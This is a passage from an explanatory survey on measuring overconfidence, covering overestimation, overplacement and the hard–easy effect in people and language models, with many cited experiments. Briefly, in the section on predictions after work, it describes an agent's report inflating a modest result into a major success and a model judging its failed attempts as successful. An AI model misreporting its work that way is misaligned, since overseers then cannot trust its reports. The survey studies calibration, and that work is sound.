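The formulas support Moore and Healy's conclusion that overprecision reduces errors of estimation. They conclude the same about errors of placement, but there the effect depends on what the person is too sure about. Suppose the student in the worked example thinks that the variance of her signal's error is 0.25 when it is really 1. She then trusts her signal too much, and on the easy quiz her underestimation shrinks from 0.57 to 0.16 points while her overplacement rises from 1.14 to 1.28. If she instead thinks people differ less than they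 do, taking vL to be 0.5 when it is really 2, her overplacement falls from 1.14 to 0.36 points.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is a rival explanation for the hard–easy effect. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other. Estimates of very high scores will therefore tend to be too low, and estimates of very low scores too high, even if the judge has no particular bias. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, traced such patterns to random error in judgment.

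Moore and Healy's theory also involves regression, but there it happens because the student reasonably discounts a signal she knows to be noisy. In the rival account, noise in people's answers and in the measurements can produce the pattern without this reasoning.

Krueger and Heck reproduced the pattern by simulating 5,000 cases, each with a true score, an estimate of that score and an estimate of the average person's score. The true score correlated at .55 with the self-estimate and at .2 with the estimate of others. Over all cases, overestimation and overplacement correlated at +.25. When Krueger and Heck averaged the estimates at each level of true score, which they treated as the ease of the task, the correlation became −.98. Because the simulation assumed only correlations, the pattern cannot by itself show that people reason as Moore and Healy suppose.

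For item confidence, the criticism goes further. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 130 data sets in which people answered two-option questions and stated a confidence between 50% and 100%. They identified two other ways in which a hard–easy effect can arise without a bias in the judge:

- Random errors at the ends of the scale can go in only one direction. Somebody who is rightly certain can slip only towards lower confidence, and somebody who is guessing can slip only towards higher.
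- Accuracy counts twice. An evaluator sorts tests by accuracy and then subtracts the same accuracy from confidence. If a judge with 75% confidence and 75% true accuracy happens to get 70% right on one test and 80% on another, the first test looks hard and shows 5 points of overconfidence, while the second looks easy and shows 5 points of underconfidence.

The second problem has a simple remedy, which Juslin and colleagues took from earlier work by Klayman and others. The evaluator splits the questions in two and uses one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence. In data from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each one-point rise in accuracy before correction, and by 0.20 points after they corrected for both problems. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected slope ran from −0.47 to +0.07, so the corrected data are compatible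 with either no hard–easy effect or a substantial one.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved when the effect must appear. Write f for average confidence on a test and d for the share of correct answers, and let sd and corr stand for the standard deviation and correlation across tests. Overconfidence falls as accuracy rises if and only if

sd(f) × corr(d, f) < sd(d)

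A judge whose confidence is unrelated to the questions meets this condition, because the correlation is zero. A judge whose confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated also meets it, because luck makes accuracy vary more from test to test than confidence does. Merkle concludes that the effect cannot be used to tell how good a judge is.

Across all the possible quizzes after which the student in the worked example expects 8.43 points, her average score is exactly 8.43. Her estimates are as good as her information allows. She appears to underestimate herself only when an evaluator who knows the true scores picks out the quizzes that turned out to be easy.

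Harvey (1997) objected that those who attribute overconfidence to regression seem to mean something quite different by the word. The regression criticism is also weaker for some experiments than for others. Moore and Healy fixed the difficulty of their quizzes in advance and averaged each over 82 people, so luck on individual questions can't explain much of their result. LifeEval compares confidence with calculated probabilities, which removes that kind of luck altogether. In both cases the hard–easy effect would probably recur in new data. But it is not evidence of a flaw in the judge's reasoning, because a judge who reasons perfectly from limited information shows it too.

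### Difficulty and the sign of a benchmark result

A single benchmark cannot show whether an AI system generally overestimates itself. If the system expects a middling score and has only noisy signals of its own performance, it will look overconfident on a hard benchmark and underconfident on an easy one. Evaluators can guard against this by testing at several levels of difficulty and by asking the system for an expected score before it sees the questions. They also need to measure difficulty and confidence on different questions.

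Comparisons between systems raise the same problem, because a benchmark that is easy for a strong system may be hard for a weak one. Suppose two systems have the same beliefs as the student in the worked example, and one scores 8 out of 10 while the other scores 2. On average, the strong system will estimate its score at 7.57 and the weak one at 2.43. The strong system underestimates itself by 0.43 points and the weak one overestimates itself by the same amount, even though both form their estimates in the same way.

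Placement also depends on who or what a system compares itself with. The rule that hard tests produce underplacement assumes that the test is about equally hard for everyone. If the two systems in this example were asked about each other, the weak one would estimate that it trails by 0.86 points when it actually trails by 6, so it would overplace itself by 5.14 points on a test it found hard. The strong system would underplace itself by the same amount.

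How questions are chosen affects overconfidence even when difficulty is the same. Juslin and colleagues compared questions that researchers had picked with questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of large German cities. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. When they compared only sets with matching accuracy, averaging 65%, the picked questions still produced 10 points of overconfidence and the random ones 5. They attribute this difference to trick questions, on which clues that usually work lead to the wrong answer. A benchmark made up of questions that earlier AI systems got wrong may contain many trick questions, and high overconfidence on it would then be weak evidence of overconfidence on the questions users ordinarily ask.

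## Measuring overestimation: predicted against actual success

To measure overestimation separately from the other two errors, an evaluator fixes a set of tasks, asks the model how many it will complete, and then runs it on all of them:

Overestimation = predicted number of successes − actual number of successes

A model that predicts 14 successes on 20 tasks and achieves 9 has overestimated itself by 5 tasks, or 25 percentage points. The evaluator can ask for the model's estimate before it starts, after it finishes, and again once it has learned some of its results, and these estimates can differ widely.

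### One forecast for a whole set

Asking a model to predict its total score measures overestimation separately from overprecision, which item confidence cannot do. Suppose two models both expect to score 14, but one is nearly certain and the other gives some probability to every total from 8 to 19. If both score 9, both have overestimated themselves by 5, however sure they were. To measure overprecision as well, the evaluator has to ask how likely the other totals are.

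If a model's probabilities are coherent, the evaluator can add up its confidence in each answer instead of asking it to predict the total. The expected total equals the sum of the separate probabilities, even when the successes depend on one another, so a coherent model whose confidence averages 70% would predict 14 correct answers out of 20. But language models are often incoherent, as when they give the four options of one question probabilities that add up to far more than 100%.

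Choosing an answer also raises item confidence. Suppose a model has no idea which of two options is right on each of 20 questions, but random error makes it give 60% to one and 40% to the other. It picks the 60% option every time, so its confidence averages 60% and its accuracy 50%. If the evaluator had asked beforehand how many of the 20 it would get right, it might have predicted 10.

Most of the evidence on AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, still comes from averaging one prediction per task. The evaluator usually asks for the prediction before the attempt, which avoids the upward push that comes from having already chosen an answer.

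*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) compared the two approaches using four models and 316 prediction tasks, based on 31 tables of data from fields such as medicine and finance. In each task, the model had to predict one column of a table from the others. Some methods asked the model to forecast its own performance from a description of the task, and others summarised its predictions and confidence for individual rows. The spread of the row-by-row predictions was a strong indicator of which tasks would go well, while the self-forecasts were comparatively unreliable. Item-level outputs may therefore be better for choosing tasks, but they don't replace asking the model what score it expects.

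### What the model sees before it predicts

A model can underestimate or overestimate its performance depending on whether the evaluator shows it the name of a test, a description of it, or the exact questions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, three of them in two settings, to predict their accuracy on the subjects of MMLU. The predictions were 8 points too low on average when the models saw only a description, and 7 points too high when they saw the exact questions.

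The two conditions also differed in what the model predicted. It gave one figure for a whole subject when it saw the description, but a probability for each question when it saw the exact questions, and Blandfort and Pawar averaged 20 of these probabilities. The reversal may therefore come from the averaging as much as from the extra information. Showing the model all 20 questions at once and asking how many it would answer correctly would separate the two effects.

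An agent's success, and therefore its measured overestimation, also depends on its tools. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents that type commands into a computer terminal to repair software, process data or configure servers. Each model estimated its probability of success without being told which harness (the software that connects a model to the terminal) it would use. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, completed 43% of the tasks in one set with one harness and 25% with another. Its predictions on that set averaged about 80%, so it would be overestimating by about 37 points with the first harness and 55 with the second. For GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, overestimation would range from about 2 to 13 points depending on the harness.

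In a fair test, evaluators tell the model which tools it will have, how many steps or minutes it may use, and how many attempts count. In one experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) told models that they could make 70 tool calls per task and updated the count after each call.

### Repeated runs and error bars

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suvarna and colleagues ran each model 32 times on every task, each time in a fresh copy of the environment, and used the share of successes as its true success rate on that task. They also asked for each prediction five times and averaged the answers. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 succeeded on 26.

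The overestimation figure needs an error bar. Let d be the predicted minus the actual success rate on one task. Overestimation is the average of d over N tasks, and its standard error is

SE = (standard deviation of d) / √N

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. N is the number of tasks, not attempts, because 32 attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Suvarna and colleagues used a bootstrap instead of this formula. They drew tasks at random from their set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result. They did this 1,000 times to see how much the result varied.

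Adding tasks usually narrows the confidence interval more than repeating attempts at the same tasks. Suppose the true gap between prediction and success has a standard deviation of 35 points across tasks, and luck on a single attempt adds a variance of 0.12. With 100 tasks, the interval is about ±10 points for one attempt per task and ±7 for 32. With 400 tasks and one attempt at each, it is about ±5, with an eighth as many attempts in total as the 32-attempt design. Repeated attempts help more if the evaluator cares only about those 100 tasks, because 32 attempts per task then narrow the interval from ±7 points to about ±1.

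Luck also distorts results from short tests. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 people and two chatbots to predict the winners of a week's American football games and then to estimate how many of their predictions would come true. On average, people expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%, so they underestimated themselves by about 2 points. But large errors in both directions mostly cancelled out in this average. A typical person's estimate was 15.7 points too high or too low.

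In the same study, ChatGPT's estimates averaged 67.1%, and its actual accuracy was 66.4%. Its estimates were off by 9.4 points in a typical week, but each week had only 12 to 16 games. A forecaster who knew that he gets exactly two-thirds of games right in the long run would still misjudge his weekly score by about 10 points on average, so ChatGPT's weekly errors were no larger than luck alone would produce.

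### Predictions before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. They showed each model the full problem, told it not to solve the problem yet, and warned it that failing after a positive prediction would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate conversation. Every model overestimated its success rate. Overestimation fell steadily as general capability rose among the Claude models, but not among the GPT and Llama models.

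Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in this experiment so that models could not solve a problem before predicting whether they would succeed. The results may therefore not carry over to models that reason before they predict.

Suvarna and colleagues used the 100 terminal tasks of OpenThoughts-TBLite and the 89 harder ones of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They tested GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. In the table, the average prediction is the success rate plus the reported gap.

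| Task set and model | Average prediction | Actual success | Overestimation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TBLite: GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| TBLite: Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| TBLite: Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | 41 |

On TBLite, the models' success rates differed by up to 31 points, while their average predictions differed by only up to 9. Most of the difference in overestimation therefore comes from how often the models succeed rather than what they predict. The extra training that produced Tmax-9B raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the average prediction by 3, so overestimation fell by 16 points.

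Predictions were lower on harder tasks. Success was 10 to 24 points lower on the harder set than on the easier one, and predictions fell by 80% to 90% of that amount. Overestimation therefore grew by only 2 or 3 points, a weak version of the hard–easy effect. Difficulty does not explain the rest of the overestimation, since even GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on a set where it succeeded 73% of the time.

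### Bias and discrimination

Overestimation is an average bias, so it doesn't show whether a model can distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. That ability is called discrimination, and psychologists also call it resolution or relative accuracy, as opposed to the absolute accuracy that bias measures.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

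Suppose two models each complete 10 of 20 tasks. The first predicts a 95% chance of success on every task it goes on to complete and 85% on every task it fails, so it overestimates itself by 40 points on average but has an AUROC of 1. The second predicts 50% for every task, so it has no bias but an AUROC of 0.5. The first model's predictions are far more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over. An evaluator who knows its bias can subtract 40 points from every prediction, since adding or subtracting a constant changes the bias by that amount and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Adjusting the second model's predictions this way would not help a user identify which tasks it will fail.

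In Barkan and colleagues' programming experiment, all the models overestimated themselves, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their predictions separated the tasks they solved from the ones they failed better than chance. Here too, this ability improved with general capability only among the Claude models, and most of them still did worse than several Llama and GPT models.

Some scores, such as the Brier score, mix the two qualities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. On TBLite, it was 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Subtracting the average bias from every prediction lowers the score by the square of the bias, which would bring the three scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. These are about the same as the scores from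 predicting each model's average success rate for every task, which would be 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24.

### Predictions during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own success better once it has started a task and seen how it is going. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that require an agent to fix reported problems in real software. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models, asking each for a new probability of success after every tool call and once more after it had submitted its work.

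All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For only four of the ten models, predictions made after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than predictions made after the first step. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures this separation, rose early on and then fell below its starting value. Their predictions first rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which improved AUROC, but then rose gradually on tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

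Cash and colleagues found a more extreme case with a game in which people and chatbots had to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that, on average, Google's Gemini predicted 10.03 correct answers, got 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.40. It therefore overestimated its score by 9.10 sketches before the game and 13.47 after it.

The drawing game provides only weak evidence for the common claim that people do better at this. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, a poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie on the first three experiments, reports that ChatGPT and Gemini both became significantly more overconfident after playing. The 150 human players became less overconfident, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

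A similar jump appears in one of Suvarna and colleagues' examples. Before attempting a certain task, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance, and it succeeded once in 32 attempts. When it later read the logs of those attempts and judged which had worked, it rated 31 of the 32 as successes. Its overestimation was 15 points before the work and 94 points after it. (They chose this task as an illustration, so it may not be typical.)

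Increases in overconfidence after a model answers may be related to models' tendency to express more confidence in an answer presented as their own. Barkan and colleagues note that *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* also found this increase in many models. That paper proposes asking for a model's confidence without asking for an answer.

Overestimation after a task can also appear in the agent's report. Suppose an agent is asked to make a program run faster and achieves a tenth of a human expert's improvement, but its report describes the result as a major success. To measure the overestimation, the evaluator would have to ask the agent what share of the expert's improvement it had achieved, then subtract the true share from its answer. The report's wording alone is harder to interpret, because an agent may present its results favourably without expecting a test to confirm them.

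### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether feedback corrects overestimation. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts. For each one, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined the contract. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model's context included all earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted.

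The experiment drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved in earlier tests and 193 that every model had failed. Barkan and colleagues adjusted the tasks for two models released later. Each contract had an even chance of coming from either group. A series of nine contracts has 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and the experiment used each order once. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would break even on average. A model that could tell the two groups apart perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

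Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about the ideal 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or decisions, and its profits stayed near zero. At the ninth contract, every model's average predicted success was still above 50%.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more by becoming more selective. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at recognising solvable tasks. Suppose a success earns $1, a failure loses $1, and five of ten contracts are solvable. If four of those five are among the model's five highest predictions, accepting all ten contracts earns nothing, but accepting only the top five earns $3. Moderate discrimination is therefore enough to make a profit once the model stops accepting nearly every contract.

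The models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities. Each model tended to accept contracts whose predicted chance of success was above some threshold and decline the rest. The thresholds reflected risk aversion, so a modest fall in predicted success led to a large fall in acceptances. The poor decisions therefore resulted mainly from overly high predictions.

Two features of the design make the learning harder to interpret. The instructions told models that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more judicious in future, so part of the change may be instruction-following rather than learning. Also, a forecaster who initially expects 80% success would reasonably move only part of the way towards 50% after eight results. A remaining gap therefore does not prove a failure to learn, though GPT-4.1's nearly constant predictions are hard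 to explain this way.

### Better predictors than stated confidence

A model's stated confidence may not be the self-rating that best predicts its failures. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales. Three of the six concerned competence (effort, ability and understanding), and three concerned feelings or motives, such as pleasantness.

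Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. The best single rating for each model improved AUROC over confidence by 7 to 10 points on average. Effort was the most informative rating for tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better for recalling facts. Ratings of feelings and motives added little.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that effort ratings gave the least over-optimistic estimates, but to calculate this they had to convert the ratings into proxy probabilities of success. A model that rates its effort at 7 out of 10 has not predicted a 30% chance of success, or any other probability. Effort ratings can still measure discrimination, because AUROC needs only a ranking. To measure overestimation, the evaluator must first decide what success rate each rating stands for, and a different conversion would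 give a different bias.

In a further test on hard tasks, models could decline a question after reflecting on their confidence or on the effort required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. Among the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2% right after reflecting on confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. GPT-5.2 mini rose from 38.5% to 45.6% and 45.7%, respectively. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved with either kind of reflection.

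Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model can predict its own results better than an outsider can. One of their nine evaluations measured MMLU accuracy, and the other eight measured conduct, such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. In one comparison, they gave a model and an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, the model's measured rates in some situations and asked both to predict its rates in others. The analyst's predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the model's actual rates, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions.

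Claude Sonnet 4 may be better than some of the models at reading such records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had six models each read the records of all six. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. The records were informative, but models had no advantage in reading their own.

These correlations measure discrimination, not bias, and most of them concern conduct rather than success. For MMLU accuracy alone, the correlations were low for both the analyst (0.19) and the model (0.10). The other models' average accuracy on each subject correlated at 0.83 with the model's own accuracy, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. An evaluator could predict a new model's weak subjects much better from other models' scores than by asking the model.

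## Measuring overplacement: comparison with other systems and people

A company choosing between two models could simply ask one of them which is better, but that model may overplace itself. To find out, an evaluator compares the lead the model expects with its real lead on the same questions:

Overplacement = (expected own score − expected other's score) − (actual own score − actual other's score)

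A model that predicts it will beat its rival by 4 points, and does, has an overplacement of zero. Another model predicts that it will get 11 of 20 questions right and that its rival will get 13. If it gets 9 and the rival gets 17, its overplacement is (11 − 13) − (9 − 17) = 6 points. It correctly predicted that it would score lower than its rival, but the gap was 8 points instead of 2.

The same formula can be rearranged to show where the error comes from:

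Overplacement = (expected own score − actual own score) − (expected other's score − actual other's score)

The lower-scoring model overestimates its own score by 2 points and underestimates the other model's by 4. Fully correcting its estimate of its own score would therefore remove only a third of its overplacement.

### Ways of asking for a comparison

Asking for the two expected scores separately gives the evaluator everything the formula needs. The question "Are you better than the other model?" is shorter, but the answer doesn't show how large a difference the model expects. The two models above would answer yes and no respectively, and both would be right, even though one of them overplaces itself by 6 points.

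Psychologists have often asked everyone in a group how they rank and counted how many place themselves in the top half. More than half of a group can reasonably believe that they are probably above the median, even though they cannot all be right. Suppose half of 100 students are strong and half are weak, and that all 50 strong students and 30 of the weak ones pass a practice test. A student who passes has a 50 in 80 chance of being strong, so 80 students are right to think that they are probably in the top half. To test fairly for overplacement, researchers have to check whether rational people could have given the same answers. *A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008) takes this approach.

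A percentile estimate shows where a model places itself in a group, but the size of the error depends on how close together the group's scores are. Suppose nine of ten rivals score between 80% and 84% and the tenth scores 60%. If a model is given these scores, predicts 85% for itself and gets 79%, it has overestimated its score by 6 points. That prediction placed it above all ten rivals, but it beat only one, so its percentile estimate was 90 points too high.

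An evaluator can also ask for the probability of beating the other on a question drawn at random. Often both will be right or both wrong, so the evaluator has to say how ties count. If a tie counts as half a win:

Chance of winning = 1/2 + (own accuracy − other's accuracy) / 2

This holds even if the two models tend to fail on the same questions. A stated probability of 60% implies a lead of 20 percentage points, which the evaluator can compare with the real lead. Winning the whole test has a different probability. A model with 75% accuracy has a 52.5% chance of beating one with 70% on a single question, but if their errors are independent, it has about a 94% chance of getting the higher total on 400 questions.

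### Choosing the reference other

Moore and Healy asked about one random participant instead of an average. Evaluators of AI systems have a further reason to do this, because "the average model" is ambiguous. Suppose five models score 4, 8, 15, 16 and 17 out of 20. Their mean score is 12, but the middle model scored 15. A model's overplacement changes by 3 points depending on which of these it takes as the average. If the evaluator instead names the five models and asks about one drawn at random, a perfectly informed model would give each score a probability of 20%. The evaluator can then use the mean of the five scores, 12, as the other model's actual score, so the result doesn't depend on which model is drawn.

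A single named rival is better when a user has to choose between two particular systems. A fixed list of systems is better for finding out whether a model tends to overplace itself in general, provided the evaluator publishes the list with version numbers. A group of people works if they have taken the same test. In every case, the actual scores of the systems or people used for comparison must come from the same questions the model answered, with the same tools and number of attempts. Scores that a rival's developer has published for another test are unsuitable, because a difference in difficulty would look like a difference in ability.

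Comparing a model with another run of itself is useful because neither run scores higher on average over many runs, so any average lead the model estimates for itself is overplacement. But if the prompt identifies the other system as a copy, the model can infer that the two should score equally on average without assessing either one's performance.

Outdated knowledge may distort a language model's comparisons with named rivals. The model learns mostly from texts collected before a cut-off date, which do not cover rivals released later. It may therefore judge its rivals by older, weaker systems, underestimate them and overplace itself. But the same texts describe its predecessors rather than the model itself, so it may also underestimate itself, which would partly cancel the first error. Nobody seems to have tested this. An evaluator could ask about rivals released before and after the cut-off,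 and show the model their recent results in half of the trials. If outdated knowledge is the cause, seeing the results should mainly improve comparisons with the newer rivals.

### Personas instead of other test-takers

There is very little evidence on overplacement in language models. No published study seems to have asked a current model to predict its own score and a real rival's on a test, and then given that test to both. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, by Xu and colleagues, comes closest to Moore and Healy's design, but it tested three older models: Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

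Xu and colleagues first looked for a way to get a model's expected score without the inflation that comes from answering. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, they showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, without having it answer them. The model answered the same questions in a separate prompt. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level.

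Compared with asking for an answer and a confidence together, the method lowered the average calibration error from 27.0 to 14.5 points for Llama, from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude and from 23.2 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (The paper's table swaps the averages for Claude and GPT-4o.) The improvement came from the harder subjects. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its calibration error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points because its estimates were now too low.

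The method is suitable for measuring overplacement because an evaluator can ask the same question about somebody else. Xu and colleagues used three roles: an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person. For the expected score, they told the model that a person called A was, for example, an expert in physics, and asked how many of the ten questions A could answer. For the actual score, they told the model that it was an expert and marked the answers it gave.

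The models' accuracy was nearly the same in every role, but their estimates followed the stereotype, high for the expert and low for the layman. Llama and GPT-4o also gave low estimates for the random person, while Claude's roughly matched its accuracy in that role. When the researchers varied the persona's gender, race and age, Llama and Claude were less confident when playing women than when playing men, again with little change in accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied across these personas.

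By the formula above, the models in Xu and colleagues' study underplaced themselves against the expert and overplaced themselves against the layman. Xu and colleagues describe this main result the opposite way, as overplacement towards experts and underplacement towards laymen, because their score subtracts the model's overestimation of itself from its overestimation of the expert or layman. This gives their score the opposite sign to Moore and Healy's.

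Neither finding shows how the models would compare themselves with real people. Suppose a model gets 7 of 10 questions right both as itself and as a "layman", and estimates that a layman would get 3. A real layman who guessed on four-option questions would average 2.5, so the estimate may be about right. But the study's formula would count it as 4 points too low, because the formula compares the estimate with the model's own answers. A persona changes the model's instructions but not its knowledge, so the model's answers as a layman can't stand in for a real layman's. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem when they told models to answer exam questions as weak students, because questions that were easy for a model mostly stayed easy.

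### Predictions about real people and other models

Exam boards record how many candidates get each question right, so researchers can check models' estimates of how well people will do. Li and colleagues gave 21 models more than 4,000 questions from medical, English and college entrance exams, together with the correct answers, and asked how difficult each question was. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty for real students, where 1 would mean that both ranked the questions in the same order. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The advanced models' ratings clustered at the easy end, so these models overestimated how well students would do.

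More recent models are somewhat better at ranking questions by difficulty. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, report correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 for Claude Opus 5 on questions from two medical licensing exams. They got about the same result from open models, mainly by asking which of two questions was harder instead of asking for a rating. But models still tend to expect too much of people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of questions in a reading and writing test. On Brazil's national exam, *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) found a usable rank order but a systematic bias in the level of difficulty. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), that bias was toward underestimating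 the difficulty, in all ten models.

A model that expects too much of people will underplace itself against them, unless it overrates itself by even more. These studies cannot show which happens, because they collected only difficulty ratings for other people. To get an expected score, the evaluator would have to ask the model what share of candidates answered each question correctly, add up the shares over the test, and ask the model a matching question about itself.

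There is even less work on rival models. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), a model reads a description of a test with the results removed and predicts a named model's score on a scale from 0 to 100. To complete the comparison, an evaluator could also ask the model to predict its own score.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports training models from five families to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. The models were not consistently better at predicting their own successes than another model's. Moore and Healy's explanation of why easy tasks produce overplacement assumes that people know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. If language models have no such advantage, easy tasks may not produce overplacement in them.

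### Bets on winning a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked models directly for their chance of beating a rival. They ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately gave its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had read the other's, and 83.3% after the closing ones.

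Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two debaters' chances of winning should add up to 100%, however unequal the debaters are. As a group, the models therefore overplaced themselves by about 23 percentage points at the start. The experiment cannot show which models did so, because a strong debater may really have a 73% chance. Prasad and Nguyen also had no reliable record of who won, since their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

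In further debates, each model faced a copy of itself. When told that their opponent was equally capable, the models initially put their chance of winning at 64.1% on average, close to the 65% that an earlier study found among college debaters. Individual models ranged from 43% to 77%. When told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models gave an average of 50.0%, which shows only that they could repeat the number.

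In one variant, the instructions described the opponent, still a copy of the same model, as a highly skilled debater. The average opening confidence was 63.9%, almost the same as against an equal. It should have been lower if the models were really comparing themselves with the opponent. They may have been stating a habitual level of confidence without considering the opponent. The prompt also encouraged them to think of their answers as dollar bets, and the size of a bet is not the same as a probability.

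### Preferring one's own answers

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and these judges tend to favour their own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

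Like the overplacement formula, and unlike a simple win rate, this measure subtracts the position an answer deserves, which it estimates from the other judges' rankings. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put its answers in about second place on average. Its bias of 0.97 places was therefore close to the largest possible, and the scale may understate how strongly it favours itself. Qwen 3.5 122B won only 30.2% of its comparisons but still placed its own answers 0.73 places too high.

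The other judges are an imperfect standard, and Ansari and colleagues had not yet finished comparing the rankings with physicians' opinions. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points lower than other models did, but its scores differed from those of 26 human experts by only 0.01 points. GPT-5.1 looked modest because the other models scored its work more generously than the experts did.

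Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models judge pairs of answers to reading comprehension questions, where one answer was right and the other was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 beat the other models 73% of the time by its own verdicts, but its true win rate was 66%. Since there were no ties, its lead was 46 points by its own verdicts and 32 points in reality, so it overplaced itself by 14 points. Weaker models underrated themselves. Regression to the mean cannot explain this result, because it would make stronger models underrate themselves and weaker models overrate themselves.

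But DeepSeek-V3 was judging answers, not making a claim about itself. Whatever led a model to choose a wrong answer will probably also lead it to prefer that answer as a judge. Mahbub and Feng tested this by having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in the judge's own style, to remove differences in style between the two. The judge's preference for its own wrong answers grew stronger. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, showing the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, which also suggests that the judges respond more to the kind of answer than to its author's name. Some of the preference is also justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that strong models favour their own answers mostly because those answers are better, though when these models are wrong they also favour their own answers more often.

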